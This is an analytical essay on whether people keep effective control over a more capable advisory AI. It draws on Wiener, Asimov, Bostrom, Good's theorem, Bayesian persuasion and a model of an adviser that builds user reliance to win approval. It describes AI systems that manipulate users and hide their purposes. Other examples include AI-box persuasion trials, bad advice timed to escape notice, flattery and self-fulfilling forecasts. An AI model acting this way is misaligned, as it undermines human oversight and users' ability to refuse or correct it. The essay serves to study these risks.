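# Whether People Could Still Overrule an Advisory AI That Is More Capable Than They Are

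## Two reassurances: people can ignore the advice, and the machine needs people

An advisory AI, or oracle, is a system that affects the world only through the answers or recommendations it gives to people. Examples include programs that suggest a diagnosis to a doctor or a route to a driver. Much of the interest in such systems comes from the prospect that they will become better than the people they advise at most of the tasks on which people want advice, whereas a chess program is better at only one. Writers have asked since about 1950 whether people could still overrule a machine like that. Their answers repeatedly offer two reassurances, that people can always ignore advice and that an AI cannot run without the people who build, maintain and power it.

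Both reassurances rest on a true premise, but it is less clear how much either one establishes, because a person can have the right to refuse advice and still be unable to refuse it in practice when refusing would matter.

### The arguments and their premises

Spelled out, the argument from refusal looks like this:

- An advisory AI changes nothing in the world except by giving answers to people.
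- An answer has no further effect until somebody acts on it.
- Anyone who receives an answer is free to do something else.
- When acting on an answer would do serious harm, enough of the people who receive it will do something else, and will do so in time.
- So an advisory AI, however capable, cannot bring about serious harm that people would have wanted to prevent.

The premises that the system only gives answers and that people are free to ignore them are close to true by definition, since they only say what it means for a system to advise. They establish that people may refuse, but the conclusion holds only if people do refuse, in the right cases and before the harm occurs. Only the premise that people will decline in time covers this. That premise is about human behaviour, so facts about how engineers have confined the machine can't show whether it is true.

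*Advice from the Oracle* (Kurtz, 2018) gives an early version of the reassurance that people can ignore the advice. Kurtz, an astronomer, wrote the essay in the early 1990s to describe what a really good system for searching the scientific literature would have to do. His model was the senior colleague whom everybody at an observatory goes to for advice. He observed that this colleague is sometimes wrong, and that the person who asked is responsible for accepting the advice. He thought the same would hold for a computer, and that the questioner would be obliged to interpret its answer and decide what to do. But a person obliged to decide may not know enough to decide well. Kurtz saw part of this difficulty himself, adding that people lose some control over their lives when a program chooses which information reaches them. He was also confident because he found it almost inconceivable that,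 in his lifetime, people would trust a machine's scientific judgements as much as they trusted the senior colleague's. He therefore expected strong limits on what people would trust machines to do, but such limits weaken as the machines get better.

The argument from dependence has a different shape:

- AI systems run on chips, data centres, networks and power stations, and people build, repair and supply all of these.
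- Without that labour the systems would sooner or later stop.
- People would withhold their labour from a system that had turned against them.
- So people hold a final check on any AI, and a system that needs to keep running has reason to stay on good terms with them.

A system could need to keep power engineers alive and at work without the engineers having any say in what it does. Roman estates depended on the labour of slaves who did not run them. Being needed gives workers power only if they can stop work together and know that they have cause to. Unlike the argument that people can refuse the advice, the argument that the machine needs people would also stop holding once there was self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with their machines and power supply, could maintain and copy themselves without human labour.

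If people fail to ignore bad advice, they could still shut the machine down, because it needs them to keep running. But this fallback probably also depends in part on their ability to refuse advice. Before shutting the system down, someone would have to judge whether it is really misbehaving, what would be lost by stopping it and what would replace it. In a world full of capable advisers, people would probably put those questions to an AI.

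### A driver and a navigation system

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or reverse a decision. Effective authority is actual influence over what people decide, whoever holds the right. A driver using a navigation system has formal authority over the route. She steers, and the police will fine her, not the software, if she drives the wrong way down a one-way street. In her own town she also has effective authority. When the system proposes the ring road, she knows it clogs at five o'clock and overrides the proposal (an override is a human decision that departs from what the AI recommended). In a foreign city at night, she follows every direction. She has the same rights as at home, but the system has nearly all the effective authority over where the car goes.

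The usual measure of such behaviour is reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow the AI's advice. High reliance isn't by itself evidence that people have lost anything, since the advice may be good, and regular overrides aren't evidence that human control is working. Suppose a trip has 100 junctions, each with one right turning and one wrong one, and the system gives bad directions at three of them. A driver who overrides it at exactly those three makes no mistakes. A second driver also overrides it three times, but at junctions where the system was right, so she makes six mistakes, three of her own and three of the system's. Both have a reliance of 97 per cent, but the second driver would have halved her errors by always following the system. The right to refuse can therefore help people a great deal or leave them worse off, depending on whether they can tell bad directions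 from good ones.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, for example by running software or operating machines. A self-driving car is an agent. The line between agents and oracles is not perfectly sharp. In a comment on *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one reader classed pocket calculators and search engines as oracles, but classed GPS driving assistants with industrial robots as machines that carry out commands. This makes some sense, because the system works out every step of the route and the driver only names the destination and turns the wheel.

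The leading AI systems of 2026 are agents as well as advisers. A model that answers questions can also write software, run it and operate other programs. Human authority is therefore easiest to keep over an AI that only advises, and if people could not keep effective authority in that case, it is hard to see how they would keep it over an agent.

### Four ways refusal can fail

People may no longer want to refuse. After some years of good routes, the driver stops thinking about routes, or she comes to like the places the system sends her. People won't refuse an adviser that can change what they believe and prefer, and an outsider would see nothing wrong, because the driver would say she agrees. This influence is hard to judge because good advice also changes minds. One test is whether she would still accept her new opinion if she saw how she had formed it, but she may not know enough about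 the adviser's methods to apply the test.

People may also be willing to refuse bad advice but unable to recognise it. A driver who is wary of her navigation system may still see nothing wrong with its directions at the next junction. She can work out the route herself, but checking advice this way gets harder as the adviser becomes more capable than the person checking. She can ask another source, which helps only if that source doesn't share the fault. Or she can wait and see what happens, which is fine for a wrong turning but no use if the harm is irreversible. How easily people notice bad advice also depends on its cause. A system with an old map goes wrong wherever the roads have changed, and drivers will notice some of those places. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims different from those of the people it is meant to serve, could give bad directions only where drivers were unlikely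 to notice.

Other people know they ought to refuse the advice but would lose too much by doing so. A courier paid by the parcel may distrust the app and dislike what it does to the streets it sends him down, but if he ignores it while his rivals follow it, he delivers fewer parcels. He alone loses income by refusing, while everyone shares the benefit. Firms, hospitals and armies can be in the same position. Refusing also gets harder over time, as a generation of drivers grows up without learning the streets and the town stops replacing its road signs. Some writers call the general pattern gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as institutions come to need them less, without any single seizure of power.

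Finally, the system may act as well as advise. People can block advice by doing nothing, but to stop an action they have to notice it is under way and step in fast enough to change it.

In the first three cases people keep their formal authority, so checking who has the right to decide would not reveal these cases. They also need different remedies: a clearer explanation might help the driver at the unfamiliar junction, but not the courier, who already understands his situation.

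### The question from 1950 to 2014

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950, is about advisers of this kind. In 2052 four great computers, the Machines, plan the economies of the world's four regions. They make recommendations, which people may or may not carry out. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, discovers small inefficiencies that should not occur and suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying instructions in order to discredit the Machines. He proposes to suppress the society, but the robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him not to bother. She explains that the Machines treat an executive's habit of departing from their advice as more data and correct later advice for it. The Machines cause the inefficiencies deliberately, to do slight damage to the careers and companies of people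 who threaten their position, and they conceal this purpose to avoid provoking resistance.

Asimov's story is not evidence, but it illustrates a gap in the argument that people are safe because they can refuse advice. Scattered and predictable refusals do not protect people from an adviser that has already taken them into account. Calvin's reply to Byerley's horror is also still persuasive. She says that humanity never was in command of its future, because it was always at the mercy of economic and natural forces. If she is right, the control people would have in a world of powerful advisers should be compared with the partial and muddled control they have had up to now.

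In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should as a species feel greatly humbled. His subject was human pride, and he did not argue that turning off the power would work. In another radio talk around the same time, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Historians disagree about how much irony he intended.

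The first sustained argument came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and must therefore always stay open to human interference. His counterexample was checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could clearly beat the people who had written them. He allowed that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they could build, but warned that they might understand it only long after it had finished its task, when their criticism could no longer control it.

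Wiener then distinguished the power to stop a machine from the information needed to know when to stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. He could halt production at any time, but he goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

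Much of Wiener's case rests on speed, which is less of a problem with an advisory system because its answer waits until somebody reads it. The trouble with information remains, and so does his comparison with slavery, which doesn't depend on speed. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both obedient and intelligent enough to be useful. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote, and he supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have governed their masters' actions. The Greek is in the position of an adviser, while the Roman has all the formal authority the law can give him. Wiener relied on the plausibility of this claim and offered no historical evidence for it, and it fits poorly with the fact that the slave remained a slave.

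Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will develop desires of its own, but a much weaker one to Wiener, whose factory owner was ruined by his own instruction. Subsidiary intentions can still surprise the person who wrote the rules, as they did whenever Samuel's program beat him at checkers.

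Samuel (1981) held the same view twenty years later. In comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's earlier essays, he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, called the fears largely unjustified, and complained of people who blamed the computer for "man's failings". He explained that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he thought them severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel admitted that the gap had narrowed a great deal since then, yet he held that the calm conclusion was "still valid". He was right that no disaster had occurred by 1981. But no computer of 1981 was more capable than its users outside a few narrow tasks, so the previous two decades had not tested Wiener's worry.

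The word "oracle" took on its present meaning in work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea at length in "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012). Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only by text. He considered such a system strictly safer than an AI free to act, but still not particularly safe. He feared that it would persuade people by exploiting their rivalries and by appealing to their better motives, since it could offer a world without poverty or disease. As evidence he cited role-playing trials in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. Three of the five gatekeepers did, although each would have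 received 10 dollars for refusing. Five trials with a 10-dollar stake prove little about officials guarding something they believe to be dangerous, but they carry some weight because the persuader was only human.

Armstrong had two further worries, which match two of the failures above. An oracle could supply brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody could detect. Or it could become so important to the economy that "we dare not turn it off", whatever it did. In that case, the machine's need for people would be less reassuring, because people would need it too, and the outcome would depend on which side could hold out longer.

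Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with two other kinds of AI. As *Superintelligence 15* summarises the chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may be long-range. Bostrom thought each could more or less do the work of the others, so the choice between them affects control but makes little difference to what they can ultimately do. He also thought it less obvious than it seems which is safest. Even an oracle that works as intended will answer the questions of whoever owns it.

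Grace also objected that being able to approve a machine's plan before the machine carries it out is less reassuring than it seems. A short description can't cover everything about the future the plan would bring, so the machine must choose what to mention. It can point out an objectionable feature only if it already predicts that people might object. If it has misunderstood their values in ways it has not identified, the plan will look fine to them, even if the machine describes it as honestly as it can. Grace added that requiring people to understand every decision before it went ahead could make things very slow, and that closely supervised AI systems might lose out to systems without close supervision.

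Her summary also describes an older exchange about whether an oracle would have goals. Proponents often say it would need none because it would just answer questions. Yudkowsky replied that a system has to direct its own thinking to find good answers, choosing what to learn and which of countless possible responses to give, and that this already amounts to pursuing goals. The disagreement matters because, if Yudkowsky is wrong, the bad advice people have to catch consists of errors, which are not designed to escape notice.

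### Positions today

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a normal technology that people can keep under control, because what a system can do depends on the power people give it as well as on its intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, thinks that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people will direct machines smarter than themselves much as a political leader directs expert staff. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts more weight on physical limits, arguing that without human help an AI would lack the workers, factories and infrastructure it would need to take control.

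By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligent system would get people to do the work it needed until it could do without them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has warned of a less dramatic course in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer shut it down by the time they see reason to.

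## Theory: what an adviser can do to someone free to refuse

In the simplest case, an adviser gives one answer to one person, who may act on it or ignore it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a person who reasons perfectly should never expect to lose by hearing the answer. This proof is the strongest theoretical support for the view that people can safely listen to an oracle because they can always refuse its advice. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good used Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which people choose whatever has the highest expected payoff by their own probabilities, to show that a coherent person always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published an early version of the argument in 1931.

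### Why free advice can't hurt an ideal reasoner

Ahmed and Salow illustrate Good's theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a $1 bet that makes a $1 profit if a horse called Red Rum wins. The gambler can hear a tipster's forecast first, for free. Suppose she gives the horse a 40 per cent chance. Without a tip, she would lose 20 cents on average by betting, so she doesn't bet. But suppose she believes that the tipster picks Red Rum half the time, and that the horse wins 70 per cent of the time when picked and 10 per cent when not. She then bets only when the tipster picks Red Rum, and expects to gain 40 cents per bet, or 20 cents per race overall. If she thought the tipster was only guessing, she would ignore the forecast and not bet, as before.

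The general proof rests on the same idea. Advice lets her choose the best act for each possible answer, whereas without advice she has to choose one act to cover every case. She could still take that one act whatever the answer turned out to be, so being able to choose separately can't lower her expected payoff (EU). In symbols, with p for each possible answer and a for each available act:

Σₚ Pr(p) · maxₐ EU(a | p) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Pr(p) · EU(a | p)

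The gambler gains the same 20 cents from a dishonest tipster if she knows that he reverses his forecasts. Red Rum then wins 10 per cent of the races in which he picks it and 70 per cent of the others, so she bets when he advises against it. Good's theorem therefore also covers a hostile adviser, as long as the listener knows how its answers relate to the truth.

Suppose instead that a bookmaker has secretly bribed the tipster to reverse his forecasts, and she still trusts him. She bets on the races he recommends, wins a tenth of them and loses 40 cents per race on average, although she was free to ignore every tip. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem because, as Ahmed and Salow point out, a tip can mislead, and listening is better only in expectation, judged by the listener's prior beliefs. The theorem protects her in practice only if those beliefs are roughly right. People can learn how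 reliable an adviser is by checking many of its answers, but this is hardest on the questions for which they most need a more capable adviser.

The proof also uses what she wanted before the advice to value the act she chooses after it. If a long conversation changes what she wants, she may choose something she would earlier have wanted to avoid, and the proof doesn't cover that case. She also needs time. Ahmed and Salow count information as free only if it uses up no money, time or opportunity. A doctor with four minutes for each patient can get a page of analysis instantly, but thinking it through takes time, and if she skips the thinking she isn't updating her beliefs in the way the proof requires. Finally, hearing the advice must not change the events at stake. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

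Ahmed and Salow think that free information can do harm even where none of this goes wrong. They imagine a clock face with 60 unmarked positions and one hand. A person who looks at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. Before she looks, somebody offers her two bets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is on an odd number and the other pays $1 if it is on an even number. Each is worth 50 cents, so she should decline both. But if she looks when the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she buys the even bet and loses. The same happens at every position, and she can't correct for it because she can't tell which three positions are still possible.

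Philosophers disagree about whether a glance gives evidence of this kind, and Ahmed and Salow accept that this is unsettled. If she puts most of her confidence in the middle position, she does better by looking after all. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* is less cautious and calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false". The clock case is unusual, but similar cases may be common with advice. A person who only roughly understands an answer can come to believe something the answer doesn't support, without being able to tell that she has.

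### When refusing gets you nothing

Good's theorem concerns what the listener can expect to gain, and it leaves open who in effect decides. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, took up that question for firms. Their "real authority" is effective authority under another name. They describe a principal, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks into the options and makes a proposal. (Economists call the subordinate the agent, a usage that has nothing to do with AI agents.)

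The two face at least three possible projects, which look alike to both of them at the outset. For each party at least one project is bad enough that neither would pick blindly. The principal investigates and, with probability E, learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns everything with probability e. A principal who is informed picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his favourite serves her interests. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. Leaving out the cost of her own investigation, her expected payoff is:

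E · B + (1 − E) · e · α · B

The factor (1 − E)e is the probability that the subordinate's proposal decides the matter. If the principal is informed 5 per cent of the time (E = 0.05) and the subordinate 95 per cent (e = 0.95), his proposal decides in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of cases. She decides in 5 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 5 per cent or so. She keeps the right to decide throughout and could reject any of his proposals.

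The superior accepts because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project is never worse for her than doing nothing and, since α is above zero, is better on average. If she rejects a proposal she can't assess, she gets nothing, and if she picks another project at random, it may be a disaster. Even with a low α of 0.2, accepting gives her an expected 0.23B, against 0.05B if she approved only what she had worked out herself. So it is in her interest to approve proposals she can't assess, even from a subordinate whose aims differ a good deal from hers.

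Without the assumption, her right to refuse matters more. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would cost the principal money. If the subordinate can give her facts she can verify, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal isn't that project. Her right to refuse then gets her information even though she starts with none. It doesn't help in this way if she can't check what he tells her, and a person advised by a much more capable system would often be unable to.

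She would then have to weigh the odds. If a proposal offers her a gain of B with probability q and otherwise a loss of 100B, she should accept only if q is above about 99 per cent. The model therefore shows that rational people would accept nearly all advice they thought was harmless at worst, but not that they would accept advice they thought might be catastrophic. A great deal then depends on whether they recognise dangerous advice.

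The principal's ignorance depends partly on how hard she chooses to investigate. What she gains from a slightly higher E is proportional to 1 − αe. This factor is 1 if she has no subordinate to rely on. If her subordinate is informed 95 per cent of the time and α is 0.9, it falls to 0.145, so extra checking is worth about a seventh as much to her. The better and more trustworthy the adviser, the less reason she has to check, even in a single decision, before any habit of reliance has formed. Overload and urgency have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives.

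In a variation of the model, the subordinate may start a project without approval, and the principal loses something by reversing it. She therefore reverses it only when she would gain more from the alternative than she would lose by reversing. People in that position could keep overruling an adviser on the largest matters while it settled all the small ones.

The model also gives a condition under which the subordinate would help the principal to check him. If she becomes informed, he ends up with her favourite project, which gives him on average a share β of the most he could get. If she stays uninformed, he gets his own favourite whenever he is informed, which happens a fraction e of the time. So he gains from helping her only if β is greater than e. A subordinate who often fails to become informed has good reason to help, but one with an e of 0.95 gains only if her favourite would give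 him more than 95 per cent of what his own would. The condition applies only to an adviser that has something to gain from the outcome, and people disagree about whether an AI adviser would.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has a reason not to interfere with her subordinate, because someone who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. An AI system presumably has the advantage that it doesn't get discouraged, so the people it advises could check and overrule it as often as they liked without getting worse advice.

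### Steering a judge who knows what is going on

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser gets his way because the principal doesn't know enough. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that in many cases one person can steer another even if she reasons perfectly, knows that he is trying to steer her, and hears only the truth. The paper explains how with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

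Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the results truthfully and in full.

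If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he investigates so thoroughly that no doubt remains, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. He does best with a test that is imprecise in a particular way. It comes out positive for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent. That makes 30 guilty and 30 innocent people with positive results. The judge knows how the test works and calculates that a defendant with a positive result is guilty with a probability of exactly 50 per cent. She is indifferent at that point, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. (Little hangs on this, since with slightly fewer false positives she would definitely prefer to convict.)

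| Per 100 defendants | No evidence | The prosecutor's test | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions of guilty people | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Convictions of innocent people | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent. She is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as she would have been with no evidence. This fits Good's theorem that free information can't lower her expected payoff. The prosecutor has arranged the evidence so that it doesn't raise her payoff either, and he gets all the benefit.

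So an adviser can change what people choose just by controlling which information exists, without deceiving them or taking away their freedom to refuse. A reviewer would find it hard to see a problem in this judge's record, because she turned the prosecutor down in 40 cases out of 100 and all 40 of those defendants were innocent.

The judge in this example is no worse off by her own standards, so it does not show that a rational person can be. The defendants might not consider the two outcomes equal, since her 30 mistakes without evidence were all acquittals of guilty people, whereas her 30 mistakes with the prosecutor's test are all convictions of innocent people. She is indifferent only because Kamenica and Gentzkow assumed that she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad.

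A prosecutor can win fewer convictions from a stricter judge. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 90 per cent, he can get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about three of them of innocent people. In general, the maximum conviction rate is the prior probability of guilt divided by the standard of proof. People who demand strong evidence before they take a dangerous step can therefore limit how far an adviser steers them towards it, although they will also turn down some good advice. Strictness does not remove the adviser's advantage altogether, because an adviser that knows how cautious a person is can supply just enough evidence to persuade her. Robertson studied a judge who gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict, and found that the prosecutor still gains even if her aversion to wrongful convictions is extreme, provided he doesn't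 underestimate it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that the prosecutor could not do better by communicating in any other way. A judge who knew he was free to lie would discount what he told her, and he would win convictions in no more than 60 per cent of cases. This limit protects only people who reason as she does. Kamenica's (2019) review defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and confines the theory to people who understand how that information is produced. Someone reading an AI's answer seldom knows what it left out or how else it could have presented the matter. Experiments must test whether AI can move actual people beyond the theoretical limit.

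The judge could also protect herself by getting evidence from elsewhere. The prosecutor's scheme depends on his controlling everything she learns. He has only brought her to the point of indifference between convicting and acquitting, so a single unexpected witness can upset the scheme. People who consult an oracle would be better placed than the judge if they had other sources it hadn't influenced.

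### What the developer rewarded

The prosecutor steers the judge because he has a stake in the verdict. An adviser with no stake in what people did with its answers would have no reason to select evidence as he does. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can build such advisers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that very capable AI could take the form of many services for particular tasks, including advice, and that "optimized advice need not be optimized to induce its acceptance".

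Drexler's argument depends on what developers reward. The developer of a system that recommends medical treatments could score it by how well all its patients do. A patient who ignores good advice then lowers the score, so training favours whatever wording gets patients to comply, including wording that frightens them. Drexler agrees that rewarding results favours manipulation. But the developer could instead score the system on how well it predicts what each treatment would do if the patient chose it. Frightening wording would then earn nothing, because the score would not depend on which treatment the patient picks.

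If the developer based such a score only on patients who followed a recommendation, the system could raise its score by discouraging the sickest patients from doing so. The developer would have to compare similar groups of patients, for example by assigning some treatments at random. Random assignment is not possible for a decision that a government makes only once.

Drexler proposes that the adviser offer several options, with projected costs, benefits and risks for each. Because nobody can be sure how people would trade one kind of benefit against another, he suggests judging options by Pareto criteria, dropping an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. People then choose from the remaining options. He expects senior decision-makers to keep this choice, since a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options.

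A reader commenting on an earlier essay about oracles objected that keeping people in the loop is slow, so anyone who relied on advice would lose to rivals who let their machines act. Drexler accepts this for missile defence and high-frequency trading but not for strategy, where there is usually time to deliberate and a plan can provide in advance for a fast response. If time is short, he adds, a leader could scan the menu and make "a quick, gut choice". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a leader who does that has an E close to zero. She still chooses among the options, but the system has decided what they are. This may be fine if the menu is good, but then her safety depends on the quality of the menu rather than on her power to choose.

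Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argues that even an oracle needs goals to find good answers. A search powerful enough to answer hard questions has side effects unless the programmers specify exactly what they want, which he thinks is much harder than it looks. No machine could obey a rule against affecting the world except through its answers, because even a computer's spinning disk slightly moves the matter around it, so somebody has to define which effects count. In a cruder failure, a system rewarded for answering questions might fill the universe with tiny users who ask easy ones. He also thinks that because "human beings are not secure systems", it is unwise to rely on the person receiving the answers.

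Yudkowsky doesn't claim that nobody could build an oracle, and Drexler claims only that an adviser need not be manipulative, so these claims are compatible. They disagree about whether an adviser should be indifferent to what happens after it answers. Drexler regards this indifference as a safeguard, since an adviser with no stake in the client's choice has no motive to influence it. Yudkowsky regards it as a danger, because an oracle that doesn't consider the consequences of its answer and care about them as the questioner would may not warn her that the plan she asked for would destroy something she values. Drexler can reply that the menu of plans should include their risks. But the system can list only the risks it has learned that people care about, which was also Grace's objection to relying on approval of a machine's plans.

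Each also makes an assumption about training. Drexler assumes that developers will choose a score that doesn't reward acceptance, and that the finished system will pursue only what they scored. Yudkowsky assumes that the search will be strong enough to exploit any gap between the score and what the programmers meant. He wrote before anyone had trained systems like today's, and he supported his assumption with general reasons, not evidence from particular machines.

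Current practice doesn't fit Drexler's assumption very well. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, then adjusting the system to give more answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to rate highly what they find convincing or agreeable, though a high rating isn't quite the same as acceptance. The essay *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways this could spoil strategic advice. The system might flatter its users when it ought to look after their long-term interests, and developers have an incentive to train away any concerns it might raise about AI development.

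Scoring an adviser on accuracy, which is closer to what Drexler has in mind, avoids rewarding flattery but brings back the problem of the bank. Rubi and Johannes warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle's answers can still manipulate the world. If a forecast can help bring about the event it predicts, a system scored on accuracy does well by making such forecasts, even if nobody rewarded it for persuasion. This is less of a worry for questions whose answers don't depend on what people believe, such as how strong an alloy is.

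Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". That seems likely, because buyers can observe appeal sooner than quality. A hospital choosing between two advisory systems would know within weeks which one its doctors preferred to follow, but it might need years to find out with which one patients lived longer.

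## Theory: whether an adviser would leave the refusal intact

The prosecutor and the judge meet only once, so he gains nothing by making her easier to persuade in later cases. A person may consult an AI adviser thousands of times, and each answer can affect how readily that person follows the next one. An adviser that does better when the person follows its advice has an incentive to make refusals rarer, while one that learns from refusals has an incentive to keep refusing easy. Designers don't have to program in either incentive, because both can follow from the adviser's goal and how sure it is of what that goal requires.

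### An adviser that earns approval

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser whose only reward is the user's approval of each answer. The model tracks the user's reliance, e, which is the probability that she does what the latest message directs. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. Reliance changes from one round to the next as follows:

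e(t+1) = (1 − d) · e(t) + h · (1 − e(t))

Here d is the fraction of her reliance that fades each round, and h is the fraction of her remaining independence that the message turns into reliance. Suppose she follows the advice 20 per cent of the time, d is 0.05 and h is 0.1. Fading lowers her reliance to 19 per cent, and the message adds a tenth of the remaining 80 points, bringing it to 27 per cent. If the adviser sent such a message every round, her reliance would level off at h/(h + d), or about 67 per cent. Oberman's example is a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right, though she still wants to go to the same places.

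In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance (h = 0). Or it can cultivate reliance with a message that is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful, which lowers its approval in that round by c. Reliance raises its approval in later rounds, because Oberman assumes that a person who already defers to the adviser questions its answers less and rates the same answer more highly. Each round's approval therefore includes a bonus of a · e.

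Whether this is a good trade depends on how much weight the adviser gives to later rounds. Its discount factor, g, measures that weight. If g is 0.95, approval in the next round counts for 95 per cent as much as approval now, approval two rounds away counts for about 90 per cent, and so on. If the person starts out fully independent, one cultivating message raises her reliance by h and the next round's approval by a · h. The gain then shrinks through fading and discounting, and over all later rounds it adds up to g · a · h / (1 − g(1 − d)). This is more than the cost c if:

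g > c / (a · h + c(1 − d))

An adviser less patient than this never cultivates reliance.

Oberman's main numerical example sets a = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and d = 0, so reliance never fades. The patience threshold is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. An adviser with a discount factor (g) of 0.95 exceeds this threshold, and its first cultivating message loses it 0.1 but gains it 0.19. As reliance (e) grows, there is less independence left to reduce, so the gain from each further message shrinks to 0.19 × (1 − e). When reliance reaches about 0.47, the gain has fallen to 0.1, and the adviser goes back to giving its most helpful answers. If reliance doesn't fade, the general formula for this stopping level is 1 − c(1 − g)/(a · h · g).

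An operator can also reset reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds, which gives the adviser less time to recover what it gives up to cultivate reliance.

| Length of relationship | Discount factor | Cultivating messages | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds, then reset | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds, then reset | 0.95 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 rounds, then reset | 0.95 | 27 | 24% |
| No reset | 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
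| No reset | 0.99 | 229 | 90% |

Oberman reports that the adviser cultivates in 16-round sessions but not in 15-round ones. The other figures here are not in the paper and come from simple arithmetic with the same values. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round gains the adviser only about 0.097 over the 14 rounds that follow, which is less than it loses by sending the message. One more round raises the gain to 0.102, just more than the loss. The adviser's best strategy therefore changes abruptly when sessions reach 16 rounds, but the person hardly notices, because a single cultivating message raises her reliance to only 1 per cent. Reliance becomes large only in much longer relationships. The adviser eventually stops cultivating of its own accord, but this is little comfort, as Oberman points out, because by then it has the influence.

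The result depends on how fast reliance fades. With the same values, if reliance faded by a tenth or more in each round, the threshold would reach 1 and no adviser would cultivate, however patient it was. Someone who consults an adviser once a month probably loses more of the habit between rounds than someone who uses it all day. The result also depends on the approval bonus. If people who relied on the adviser rated its answers no higher than other people did, the adviser would gain nothing by cultivating.

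Oberman works out the best strategy for an adviser with this reward, but training might not find it. If a developer trains a chatbot on ratings of separate answers, the chatbot gets no credit for approval in later conversations, so it has little incentive to work towards it. Rewarding an assistant for keeping its subscribers for a year creates a much stronger incentive. The same system could therefore be harmless in short sessions but build up users' dependence once it had a long memory and a long-term reward. A safety test limited to short conversations would miss this.

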